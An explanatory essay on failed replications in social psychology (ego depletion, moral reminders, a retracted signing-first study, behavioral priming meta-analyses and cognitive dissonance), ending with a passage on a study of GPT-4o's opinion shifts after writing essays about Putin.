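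The first task demanded a lot of effort but may not have tired people enough to test the theory. In the 36-laboratory study, the depletion group rated it as far more difficult and effortful than the control group did (d = 1.64), but only slightly more tiring (d = 0.24). Writing without "a" and "n" produced a very large difference in reported effort (d = 3.09), yet the effect on the later estimates was only d = 0.01. The theory failed a strong test if exerting self-control is enough to deplete people, but the test was weak if they also have to feel tired.

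Baumeister can reasonably choose the second answer, and he now writes that "ego depletion is a kind of fatigue". But most of the published studies also used first tasks that took less than 10 minutes. If tasks like these barely tire people, something other than depletion must explain why so many of those studies reported large effects. The argument defends the theory against the failed replications, but it also undermines the experiments that made people believe it.

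Baumeister and colleagues also suspect that multi-lab projects are biased toward failure. They reason that a researcher with a new theory needs a significant result and so works to engage participants, while someone collecting data for a large replication can publish whatever the result. Only 4 of the 36 projects they reviewed in social psychology succeeded, and none of the complete failures included live social interaction. That pattern deserves further study, but the ego-depletion projects are poor examples of indifferent researchers, because nearly all of the 2016 laboratories expected to find an effect and supporters of the theory helped to design the 36-laboratory study.

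Baumeister and colleagues argue that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. They cite the 12-laboratory project, which was one of the four successes, along with hundreds of significant results, several preregistered studies and evidence from workplaces. Their argument depends on counting any significant result as a success, including one less than a sixth as large as the 2010 estimate. Baumeister also argues that luck can't explain the published studies, since it would have produced just as many results in the opposite direction. That reasoning is convincing only if results in both directions were equally likely to be published, and he and his colleagues accept that journals prefer significant findings that support a hypothesis.

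He also says that an editor made Vohs and colleagues feature their failed analysis and bury the successful one in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the published abstract reports the effect of d = 0.08 in the full sample and calls it statistically significant. Featuring the failed analysis was also the right choice, because they had committed to it in advance.

### From running out to holding back

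Ego depletion theory has changed since 1998. It originally held that self-control fails when people use up the energy it requires. But researchers found that depleted people could still do well if they had a strong enough incentive, which should be impossible if they had no energy left. Baumeister concluded that people start conserving energy before it runs out. He compares this to muscle fatigue, where people with tired muscles can still exert their full strength for a cash reward but are even more tired afterwards.

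Baumeister and Vohs write that depleted people will still spend energy when a task is exceptionally demanding, when it matters to them, or when they expect to recover soon. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, also emphasizes energy conservation over exhaustion.

There was a good reason for the revision, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If people do worse on the second task, they are conserving energy. If they do equally well, perhaps the task mattered to them or they were looking forward to a rest. If they don't feel tired, the first task failed to deplete them. Researchers can't check by measuring the energy directly. Glucose was the leading physical candidate, but *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*, a 2025 paper, notes that meta-analyses have cast doubt on it.

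The revised theory still rules out some results, as long as researchers specify the conditions before they see the data. If the first task leaves people clearly tired, the second has no special importance and nobody expects a break, the theory predicts worse performance on the second task. A large study that found no such drop would be evidence against it. The comparison with muscles also implies that people who make a special effort on the second task for a reward should do particularly badly on a third, because they have used up what they were saving.

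The most informative experiment would test whether self-control has its own energy supply. If it does, an hour of resisting impulses should weaken later self-control more than an hour of equally tiring work that requires no restraint. If both have the same effect, ordinary fatigue is enough to explain the result.

Inzlicht and Schmeichel offer a rival account that doesn't involve an energy supply. They argue that effort is unpleasant, so after a period of effort, people become less willing to exert themselves and more interested in things they enjoy. Vohs and colleagues asked participants how motivated they had been on the second task and found almost no difference between the groups (d = 0.04), which the original theory predicts but the rival account does not. But performance hardly differed either, so there was very little depletion for either theory to explain.

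### A much longer first task

If the first tasks in earlier studies were too weak, a stronger one should produce a larger effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people do a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes and then a go/no-go task, in which they pressed a key for some signals and held back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effects ranged from d = 0.31 to d = 0.35, with almost no variation beyond chance.

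This study is much better evidence than anything before it. Baumeister believes it should settle the matter and calls the effect medium or large, but at d = 0.33 it falls between the conventional values for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). A random person from the comparison group would outperform a random depleted person about 59% of the time. The study also weakens his argument that an experiment needs live social interaction to produce the effect, because some of the samples took part online.

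Inzlicht, who says he has worked with Dang in the past, accepts the new result and calls the evidence compelling, but he disagrees about what it means. His reply, *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, argues that psychologists have known for over a century that long effort makes people perform worse. Defenders of ego depletion had claimed something more specific, that a few minutes of self-control could drain a special resource, and had published a paper arguing that it was not just fatigue. An effect that takes more than half an hour to appear does not support that claim. He also thinks the new study does not support earlier findings about prejudice, impulse buying and decision-making, since nearly all of them relied on brief tasks. Researchers would have to test each one again, with about 320 participants per study.

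Inzlicht's argument is stronger. He and Baumeister both cite doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day and medical workers who wash their hands less often toward the end of a shift. These people have been working for hours, and their work involves much more than self-control. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024) found that after long, demanding mental tasks, people behaved more aggressively in economic games and parts of their brains showed activity resembling sleep. The researchers describe this state as fatigue, and assuming a special store of willpower as well would explain little more.

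None of this is reason to expect an AI model to give in after several refusals. A conversation does not change a model's weights, so refusals cannot deplete anything in them. If a model becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, the cause is probably a context-window effect, which developers can test for directly.

### Recalling the Ten Commandments

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) argue in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* that people cheat a little, but only as much as they can excuse, and that a reminder of moral standards should make even a little cheating harder to excuse. Their argument rests on an idea about self-image much like the one behind the "cheater" study.

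To test this, the researchers gave students four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10. Before the test, some students listed ten books they had read in high school and others wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. Some handed in their work for checking, while others only reported a score, which they could exaggerate. Students whose work was checked solved about three grids. Among those who could cheat, the students who had listed books claimed an average of 4.2 grids and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.8. The effect size was d = 0.48, and the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

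Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organized a replication across 25 laboratories. In the main analysis, which included 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, participants who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids if they had recalled the Commandments than if they had listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even the largest reduction in that interval, 0.09 grids, is only about a sixteenth of the reduction that Mazar and colleagues reported.

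Many participants did this task in the same packet as the hostile-sentence experiment, so Wyer's concern about distraction applies here too. A distracted person might write down "Thou shalt not steal" without thinking much about it. Still, anyone using moral reminders in ordinary life has to expect distracted people, so an effect that needs a quiet room and full attention would have little practical value.

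The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that this reminder reduces cheating, but weaker evidence against the theory behind it. Guo and colleagues found a small effect of the word "cheater" in Japan, which a desire to see oneself as honest could explain. The theory could be right about why people limit their cheating even if listing commandments does not affect how they see themselves. So even a plausible theory about self-image does not show that a specific intervention works.

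### Signing before filling in the form

People usually sign a form at the bottom, after they have decided what to report. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed moving the signature to the top, so that people would think about honesty before they had a chance to lie. It reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment in which a car insurance company's customers reported their odometer readings. Lower mileage could mean lower premiums. In the field data, which covered 13,488 policies, customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 26,100 miles, roughly 10% more than the 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. This suggested that signing first had made people more honest.

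Having people sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form was cheap and easy, and several government agencies adopted the idea. AI developers could similarly have a model affirm its honesty before it answers. However, a language model bases its answer on the text that comes before it, so a pledge can influence the answer only if it comes first, whether or not signing first works in people.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) retested the effect in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, with all five of the original researchers taking part. The team ran five conceptual replications with 4,559 people and one preregistered close replication with 1,235, and signing first did not make people more honest in any of them. They had not set out to discredit the finding, and the original researchers had good reason to want it to hold up.

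While preparing that paper, the team reexamined the insurance data and found that customers who signed at the bottom had started with about 15,000 more miles on their odometers, on average, than those who signed at the top. If the company had assigned forms at random, two groups that large should have started with almost identical averages. The team treated the difference as a failure of random assignment and made the data public.

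Other researchers then found more serious problems in the file, and Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioral scientists, published their analysis in August 2021. Most drivers cover moderate distances and a few drive very long ones, but in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and none was higher. People often round odometer readings, but the later readings showed no sign of rounding. About half of the rows also appeared to be near copies of other rows, with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added to the earlier reading, and the apparent copies were in a different font.

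Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper the following month. In 2023, the blog published evidence that someone had also tampered with data from one of the laboratory experiments. Dan Ariely, who obtained the insurance data, and Francesca Gino, who was responsible for that laboratory experiment, both deny falsifying anything.

### Fabrication and failure to replicate

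The evidence against signing first comes from replications with nearly 5,800 people, which researchers published in 2020, more than a year before the journal retracted the original paper. The discovery of fraud in the insurance experiment removed the claim's most impressive support but did not disprove it, because fabricated data are no evidence either way.

A failed replication is not evidence of fabrication either. Honest researchers who run small studies and publish the ones that work will produce many false or exaggerated findings, which is enough to explain most of the early research on ego depletion. Researchers detect fraud by examining the original data for traces such as impossible distributions and duplicated rows. A new experiment can't reveal fraud, because an honest study and a fabricated one may fail to replicate in the same way.

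The two problems also call for different corrections. A meta-analysis can include an honest small study and give it little weight, because the study still contains some information. A fabricated study contains none, so anyone who has averaged it with other results has to remove it and recalculate. If the 2020 replications had succeeded, signing first might still be good advice, even though the insurance data would still be worthless.

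## How many positive studies can add up to weak evidence

Hundreds of honest studies can support an effect that is tiny or does not exist. A reader who looks up behavioral priming will find several hundred experiments, most of them positive, and may reasonably doubt that so many researchers could be wrong. But a count of positive studies means little without knowing how many studies failed to find the effect and how much freedom researchers had in analyzing the data.

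### How a weak effect gathers support

Small samples inflate published effects. The walking experiment had only 15 students in each group, so a difference had to be about d = 0.75 or more to be statistically significant. If the old-age words really slowed people by d = 0.2, about one experiment in 13 would find significant slowing, and those experiments would report an average effect of around 0.9, more than four times the true one. The published effects were 1.04 and 0.79, roughly what we would expect if the true effect were that small and only significant results were published. Later researchers who trust such numbers will think small samples are enough and repeat the problem.

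Flexible analysis makes false positives more common. Researchers have to decide which participants to exclude, which outcome to report, which other variables to adjust for and when to stop collecting data. If there is no effect, a single planned test has a 5% chance of a significant result, but someone who can choose among seven independent tests has a 30% chance of at least one. Tests on the same data overlap, so it usually takes more than seven to reach 30%, but there are often many more to choose from. Psychologists call it p-hacking when researchers try analyses until one is significant. Researchers may not realize they are doing it, because it feels natural to look for mistakes only when an analysis doesn't work.

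The research program that the Center for Open Science summarized in 2026 shows how much these decisions can matter. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently decided how to test the same question with the same data. Only 34% of their results came within 0.05 of the original effect size, measured as d. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but in 24% they found no effect or nothing conclusive. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could sometimes have chosen a defensible analysis that produced it.

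Another problem is publication bias. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers often don't write up the others. When Tyner and colleagues examined all the outcomes in 200 papers from the social and behavioral sciences, they estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims had significant results. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 35% power would produce significant results only 35% of the time, so a complete record of low-powered research could not have a rate that high.

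Researchers can also turn a failure into a new positive finding by proposing a moderator, a condition that changes the size of an effect. After an experiment fails overall, they may check whether it worked for women, for anxious people or for people from a particular culture. If there is no effect in anyone, testing ten separate subgroups still gives a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The resulting paper seems to explain when the effect occurs, and gets counted as further support for it. In the professor study, for example, the apparent advantage for men disappeared in the large replication. Some moderators are real, but researchers need new data to confirm them.

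### The chance that a significant finding is true

In 2005, John Ioannidis used hypothetical scenarios to show how low power, questionable research practices and many false hypotheses could together produce more false findings than true ones, as Replication Index's *Power Failure Revisited* recounts. The calculation needs the power of the studies, the false-positive rate and the prior, which is the chance that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it:

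**Chance that a significant finding is true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))**

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so the prior is 10%. With power of 35%, they get significant results for 35 of the true hypotheses. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they also get significant results for 45 of the 900 false ones. Only 35 of the 80 significant findings, or about 44%, are then true. If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 30%, the false hypotheses produce 270 significant results, and the share of significant findings that are true falls to 35 out of 305, or about 11%.

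These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of social psychologists' hypotheses is true. With a prior of 0.50, the same two false-positive rates would give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.54. The example also leaves out that flexible analysis makes true effects easier to find. If this raised power to 0.60, the 0.11 would become 0.18. But surprising hypotheses should generally get lower priors, and many findings in social psychology became famous because they were surprising.

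By the same arithmetic, additional positive studies may add little evidence. With power of 0.35 and a false-positive rate of 30%, a significant result is almost as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. Starting from a prior of 0.10, it would take 15 positive studies in a row to make the hypothesis more likely true than false, even if nobody hid any failures. A single successful replication with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate would do more. If it followed just one of the weak studies, it would raise the probability that the hypothesis is true from 0.11 to 0.71.

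### The priming meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. This reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that most of the studies share.

In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues pooled 352 effects from experiments that primed people with words related to behaviors or goals, and found an average effect of d = 0.35. One of them, Dolores Albarracín, later defended the result in a paper with Wenhao Dai. *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts* (2021) describes the publication bias as mild and points out that no correction eliminated the effect. It also notes that the meta-analysis included an unusually large share of unpublished studies, which should reduce the bias. But the blog Data Colada uses this meta-analysis as an example of how meta-analysts who collect every study they can find may include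 invalid ones that deserved to go unnoticed.

Albarracin and Dai also write that a primed person is "close to twice as likely" to perform a behavior, but this misreads an odds ratio of 1.89 as a ratio of probabilities. If half of unprimed people would do something, that odds ratio means about 65% of primed people would.

In the largest analysis, *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues pooled 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average of d = 0.37. They also found signs of publication bias. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and the average was 0.39 in published reports but 0.26 in unpublished ones. They estimated how large the effect would be under several assumptions about the missing studies.

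| Method | Average d |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| PEESE: extrapolate to a perfectly precise study, using each study's variance | 0.29 |
| Selection model: researchers shelve most nonsignificant results | 0.27 |
| PET: extrapolate in the same way, using the standard error | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity analysis: journals are 10,000 times as likely to publish significant results | 0.14 |
| Selection model: researchers also shelve significant results in the wrong direction | 0.03 |
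| No correction, preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real and remains robust after correction for bias. Most of their corrected estimates are above zero, and some of the corrections rest on severe assumptions. The estimate of 0.03, for instance, shows how small the effect could be if bias were extreme, and isn't a best guess.

But their reason for setting that estimate aside is weak. They prefer the version that gives 0.27 because their data include negative effects as well as positive ones. That doesn't show that researchers were equally willing to publish significant results in either direction. If a theory predicts that old-age words slow people down, a researcher who finds that they speed people up has an awkward result and may well not publish it.

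The choice between PET and PEESE matters too. By convention, researchers use PET to test whether any effect remains. If one does, they report the PEESE estimate, which here is about twice as large as the PET estimate. The PET estimate was narrowly significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.279. Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work* (2026) points out that it would not have been significant at a stricter 1% threshold. Dai and colleagues would then have reported the PET estimate of 0.15.

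The preregistered studies are the hardest result for defenders of priming to explain. Dai and colleagues reply that 13 effects are too few to be conclusive, that most came from replications, that replicators can also make choices that produce a false negative, and that failed replications may be easier to publish than successful ones. These are fair cautions, but the confidence interval runs from -0.20 to 0.24, which allows for a small effect but excludes an average of 0.37. An earlier meta-analysis of money priming found a similar pattern, with d = 0.31 overall and d = 0.01 in preregistered studies.

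### What the average leaves out

In August 2026, Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist behind Replication Index, published a long list of objections to the 2023 analysis. His tone is hostile, and he acknowledges in an earlier post on the same paper that ChatGPT wrote part of that post. But anyone can check his main points against the tables Dai and colleagues published.

In Replication Index's *Priming*, Schimmack objects that a positive average does not make an effect robust. The studies varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to what the next study will find. Researchers usually express that uncertainty as a prediction interval, which Dai and colleagues did not report. Their variance estimates imply an interval from about -0.4 to 1.15, with nearly a fifth of true effects below zero. Some kinds of priming might work well while others do nothing or have the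 opposite effect.

That would still be useful if researchers knew which kinds worked. Dai and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for pictures than for words, and for socially desirable behavior than for neutral behavior. Neither difference is nearly enough to predict which experiments will work. Schimmack argues that defenders should name one procedure that reliably produces the effect and demonstrate it in a large preregistered study. This is a reasonable request, much the same as the one Kahneman made in 2012.

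He also doubts that the analysis tests the most controversial claim, that people don't notice the influence. About 84% of the effects came from cues that participants could see, and only 38% came from studies in which researchers questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. The objection is somewhat persuasive, although the average effect was almost the same with such questioning (0.37) as without it (0.36).

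### What researchers can learn from z-curve

Schimmack's other main argument relies on z-curve, a statistical method he helped develop. A z-score is the distance between a result and zero, measured in standard errors. A result becomes significant at 1.96, and a study with 80% power will produce a score of about 2.8 on average. Many scores will lie well above 2.8 if most studies have high power, but scores will bunch just above 1.96 if most studies have low power and researchers publish the successes.

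Z-curve uses the distribution of the significant scores alone to estimate two quantities. The expected replication rate is the share of significant results that would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly, with new samples of the same size. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies run, including unpublished ones, that should have been significant. If the discovery rate is far below the share of published results that are significant, many nonsignificant results are probably missing from the literature.

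Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) reports two z-curve analyses. In the first, from 2022, Sotola reanalyzed the literature that Weingarten and colleagues had collected. About 76% of the results were significant, but Sotola estimated the average power at only 12.4%. In the new analysis, Schimmack used data from Dai and colleagues and estimated a replication rate of 34% and a discovery rate of 19%. The confidence interval for the discovery rate went as low as 5%.

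If none of the effects existed, chance alone would make 5% of the results significant. Schimmack's best estimate is that up to 23% of the significant findings could be false, but the uncertainty is so great that all of them could be. He concludes that we can't tell from these studies whether any of the effects are real, but he does not claim to have shown that priming never happens.

Z-curve's most important assumption is that once a result is significant, its size does not affect whether researchers publish it. Pek and colleagues found in simulations that if researchers also favor larger effects, z-curve overestimates the discovery rate by about 10 percentage points. Schimmack replies that correcting for this would reduce his estimate to 9% and make the case for priming even weaker. The biostatistician Erik van Zwet argues that z-curve estimates the discovery rate poorly in general. Replication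 Index responds that van Zwet's own models make no allowance for selective publication, which may be true but doesn't show that z-curve's estimates are accurate. Any such estimate requires researchers to infer the number of unseen studies from the ones they can see.

*Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes another way to estimate the discovery rate, along with the number of missing studies. The method starts from meta-analysis models that correct for publication bias and uses them to calculate what the results would look like without that bias.

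The estimates also depend on the kind of bias. Schimmack's main analysis assumes that researchers ran many studies and hid the failures. When he assumed instead that they ran fewer studies and p-hacked them until the results were significant, the estimated discovery rate rose to 43% and the estimated replication rate to 52%. If so, most of the effects would be real and should be easy to replicate with larger samples.

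### Why old studies and new replications disagree

That prediction has failed, since none of the 52 close replications by independent teams succeeded. Low power can't explain this if the typical effect is close to the published average. The median failed replication had 132 participants, enough for a 56% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.37, so dozens of studies like that would not all miss it by chance.

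The simplest explanation for why the old and new studies disagree is that researchers could choose which old results to publish and how to analyze them, while multi-lab replications leave little room for either choice. Pooling more of the old studies makes their average more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

Albarracin and Dai offer a different explanation. They say critics have repeated a handful of old studies without first checking that the cues still bring the right ideas to mind in a new population. They also argue that a cue's meaning depends heavily on context. In one experiment, people who had been playing a game cooperated less after seeing the words "nice act" and more after seeing "act nice", apparently because the first phrase suggested they had already been nice enough.

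Checking the cues is good advice, but the laboratories that retested hostile priming in 2021 checked theirs and still found almost nothing. The argument about context also makes these findings harder to use. If swapping two words can reverse an effect, an average across hundreds of different cues can't predict what any particular cue will do.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) found that effect sizes depended more on which effect was being studied than on the sample or setting. Task order and whether people took part online or in a laboratory made very little difference, and results varied little between Western and less Western cultures. Some priming effects could still be unusually sensitive to context, but a difference in setting should not be the default explanation for a failed replication.

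### How often findings replicate

The record of large replication projects is the best starting point for judging a psychological finding when you know nothing else about it. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Replication Index puts the replication rate for the social psychology experiments at 25%.

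Later projects found somewhat higher replication rates. *Many labs 2* tested 28 classic and recent findings, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the findings (54%) replicated. In the 2026 project by Tyner and colleagues, 49% of 58 psychology papers replicated. None of these samples represents the whole field, so the differences between them don't show that psychology has improved.

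The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from combining each original result with its replication, so any bias in the original also affects the combined result. The usual criterion is a significant result in the same direction as the original. Across all fields, replications of 9.7% of the papers produced a significant result in some other pattern and so did not meet it.

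The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence, such as its p-value, predicted replication success better than the experience and expertise of the original or replication team. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If the original estimate is exactly right, a replication of the same size has about a 54% chance of success when the original p-value was 0.04, and about a 91% chance when it was 0.001. Published estimates tend to be too high, so the real chances are lower, especially for results that only just reached significance.

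Informed people can also make useful forecasts of whether a finding will replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, two groups of forecasters correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. But different measures of a finding's credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that does well on one may do badly on the others.

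Some effects have held up very well, including semantic priming and the Stroop effect (the delay in naming an ink color that clashes with the word). Others have held up but are smaller or narrower than first reported, such as the effect of the word "cheater" on cheating and the loss of self-control after a long, demanding task.

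## Cognitive dissonance in people and in GPT-4o

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that people supposedly feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done. In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that this discomfort pushes people to remove the conflict, often by changing their beliefs. The theory is in most psychology textbooks. Drawing on it, researchers reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its stated opinions in the same way as people, and concluded that the model had developed something like a human sense of self. That conclusion depends on a human effect that the largest experiment ever run on the theory had failed to find a year earlier.

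### Writing against your own opinion

Psychologists often test the theory with a procedure called induced compliance. They get people to act against their own views, usually by writing a short essay for a position they oppose, and then ask for their views again. In early experiments, researchers varied how much they paid participants. A large payment gives people an obvious excuse for defending a policy they oppose, so those paid very little should feel more dissonance.

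Later researchers mostly varied choice instead. They told some participants that writing the essay was up to them and simply told others to write it. According to the theory, participants who believe they could have refused should move further toward the position they argued for, because they can't blame the experimenter as those given no choice can.

The comparison between high and low choice matters because writing an essay can change someone's mind for a simpler reason than dissonance. A student who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher tuition may find one or two convincing. But this self-persuasion should be about as strong whether or not the student had a choice. If the students who felt free to refuse change their minds more, something else must be going on, and dissonance is a natural candidate.

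In 1983, Croyle and Cooper ran a typical experiment of this kind with 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on their campus. Ten were reminded that they could refuse and then wrote in favor of the ban, ten were told to write in favor of it, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who had chosen to argue for the ban changed their attitudes more than the others, with an effect size of d = 2.40. For comparison, the difference in height between 14-year-old and 18-year-old girls is about d = 0.5. With only ten people in each group, an effect had to be at least about d = 0.94 to be statistically significant.

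### The 39-laboratory test

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based their experiment on the 1983 study but changed parts of it. Induced-compliance studies vary so much that there was no standard version to copy, and the researchers wanted to fix known weaknesses. In the 1983 study, for example, one comparison group argued for what they already believed, which may have strengthened their views and widened the gap between groups. The new comparison group wrote about a different topic.

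The project was a registered report for which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Nearly all the laboratories used a possible tuition increase as the topic, but one used harder exams and another used classes at 6 a.m.

Each student sat at a computer and read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase in tuition. The committee supposedly had enough arguments against the increase and now wanted only arguments for it. The student then called the experimenter over. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told the student to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely voluntary, waited for the student to agree, and handed over a form to sign. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. Students in the comparison group also got a choice, but they suggested other topics for future committees.

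Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the university should raise tuition. In 37 of the laboratories, students had answered the same question in a survey at least a week earlier, so the researchers could also measure how much those students' answers changed.

| Group | How free they felt to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
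|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder about choice made students feel much freer to decline (d = 0.77), but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Support for the policy was slightly lower in the high-choice group than in the low-choice group (d = -0.03, 95% CI -0.10 to 0.04). The groups also barely differed in how much their support had changed since the earlier survey (d = 0.02, 95% CI -0.07 to 0.11). Both intervals exclude even the effect of 0.20 that Vaidis and colleagues had planned for, which was far below the published estimates.

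Students who freely argued for the policy in an essay ended up more favorable to it than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). They had also changed more since the earlier survey (d = 0.31, interval 0.22 to 0.41). But they still strongly opposed the policy, with an average of 2.60 out of 9. The comparison group also became about half a point more favorable without defending the policy, so without that group, the essay's effect would have seemed about twice as large.

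Earlier researchers often excluded participants who refused to write the essay or included an argument for their own side. This can bias the results, because the people with the strongest views are the most likely to resist the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues kept these participants in the main analysis and removed them in a second one, but the effect of choice was still close to zero (d = 0.015). Results did not vary significantly between laboratories, even though several had found the classic effect in earlier studies.

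It is harder to decide whether the essay's effect supports dissonance theory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the project's two leaders, says that this result "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. Some versions of the theory require only a conflict between belief and action, whether or not the person chose the action. Students who argued for the policy reported feeling more conflicted than the comparison group (d = 0.58) and somewhat more uncomfortable (d = 0.22).

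Among students who freely argued for the policy, those who reported more discomfort were less favorable to it afterwards. If discomfort makes people change their minds, they should have been more favorable. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, partly because the students reported their feelings after giving their opinions. Some may have felt better by then because they had already changed their minds. Self-persuasion could also explain why the essay changed attitudes and why choice made no difference, and the experiment wasn't designed to rule it out.

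### Whether the low-choice group had too much choice

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who defend the classic effect, pointed out in a 2024 commentary that participants in the low-choice group rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. If these participants felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why both groups changed by the same amount.

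Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, made a related argument and reanalyzed the data using how free each student reported feeling instead of the instructions the student had received. Students who argued for the policy moved toward it only if they reported high freedom of choice. They also suggested that participants now start experiments with a stronger sense of choice because consent forms emphasize that participation is voluntary.

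Sleegers and several others from the replication team replied to both commentaries. For *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), they collected 61 studies that reported how much choice people felt they had. The replication's low-choice group did feel freer than most earlier low-choice groups. But in nine earlier studies, the low-choice group felt even freer, and the researchers interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory.

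They also explained that the reanalysis can't show that feeling free causes people to change their minds, because nobody randomly assigned students to feel free. A student who hates the idea of higher tuition may feel less free when asked to defend it and may also be less likely to change position, even if neither causes the other. In the comparison group, students who felt freer became less favorable to the policy, and it isn't clear how dissonance theory would explain that.

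The two defenses are also hard to reconcile. If attitudes change more as people feel freer, the high-choice group, whose members felt two points freer on average, should have changed at least slightly more. The groups would change equally only if dissonance depended on a threshold that nearly everyone in both groups had passed. But then it is odd that felt freedom was correlated with attitude change within those groups. A more complicated relationship might fit both results, but someone would have to specify it and test it on new people.

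Critics suggested several other causes, including the pandemic, a filler task before the essay, essays that were too long and an experimenter who looked nervous in a training video. They argued that students may have blamed their discomfort on masks and other pandemic precautions, and so had no need to change their minds. But Sleegers and colleagues point out that this should have eliminated the effect of the essay too. They also note that if a short filler task is enough to remove the effect, dissonance should rarely appear in ordinary life, where people are almost always busy with something.

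Their review of older studies is a stronger reason for doubt than any of these replies. They found 104 studies that had varied choice and used this kind of essay, with a median of 13.5 people per condition. They calculated that a study needs 86 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, which is typical of published effects in social psychology. None of the older studies had that many people, and none was preregistered.

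A 2011 meta-analysis reported an average effect of d = 0.81 for induced compliance. At the median sample size, only differences of about d = 0.8 or more are significant, so publication bias could account for much of that average.

Sleegers and colleagues tested one procedure and do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, which also rests on others, such as studies of how people justify effort or regard an option after choosing it. A choice effect might also appear under conditions that nobody has yet specified. But anyone who now says that people change their minds more when they choose to write the essay is giving many small studies more weight than one very large one.

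### Asking GPT-4o about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted induced compliance for GPT-4o. Their first study used 150 separate conversations. GPT-4o wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, a negative one in another 50, and in the rest an essay about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers told the model that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write but that one kind would be more useful.

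The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated, and that it should ignore the essay and rate Putin from its "broad knowledge of Putin and the world". It rated his leadership, effect on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on four seven-point scales. The ratings were still much higher after positive essays (d = 2.16) and much lower after negative essays (d = 1.80) than after the essays on statistics.

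Lehr and colleagues recognized that this could be a simple context-window effect, since more praise is a likely continuation after a page of praise for Putin. They reasoned that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice, so their second study compared the "freely choose" prompt with one that demanded a particular essay. They ran 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Before they saw the results, they predicted that choice would make no difference, since the model presumably had no sense of self.

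The table shows the average rating of Putin in each condition. Zero is roughly the average for the whole study, and the units are standard deviations of all the ratings.

| Essay | No choice | Choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | 0.395 (d = 0.98) |
| Normal distribution | -0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Negative about Putin | -0.913 | -1.081 | -0.168 (d = 0.25) |

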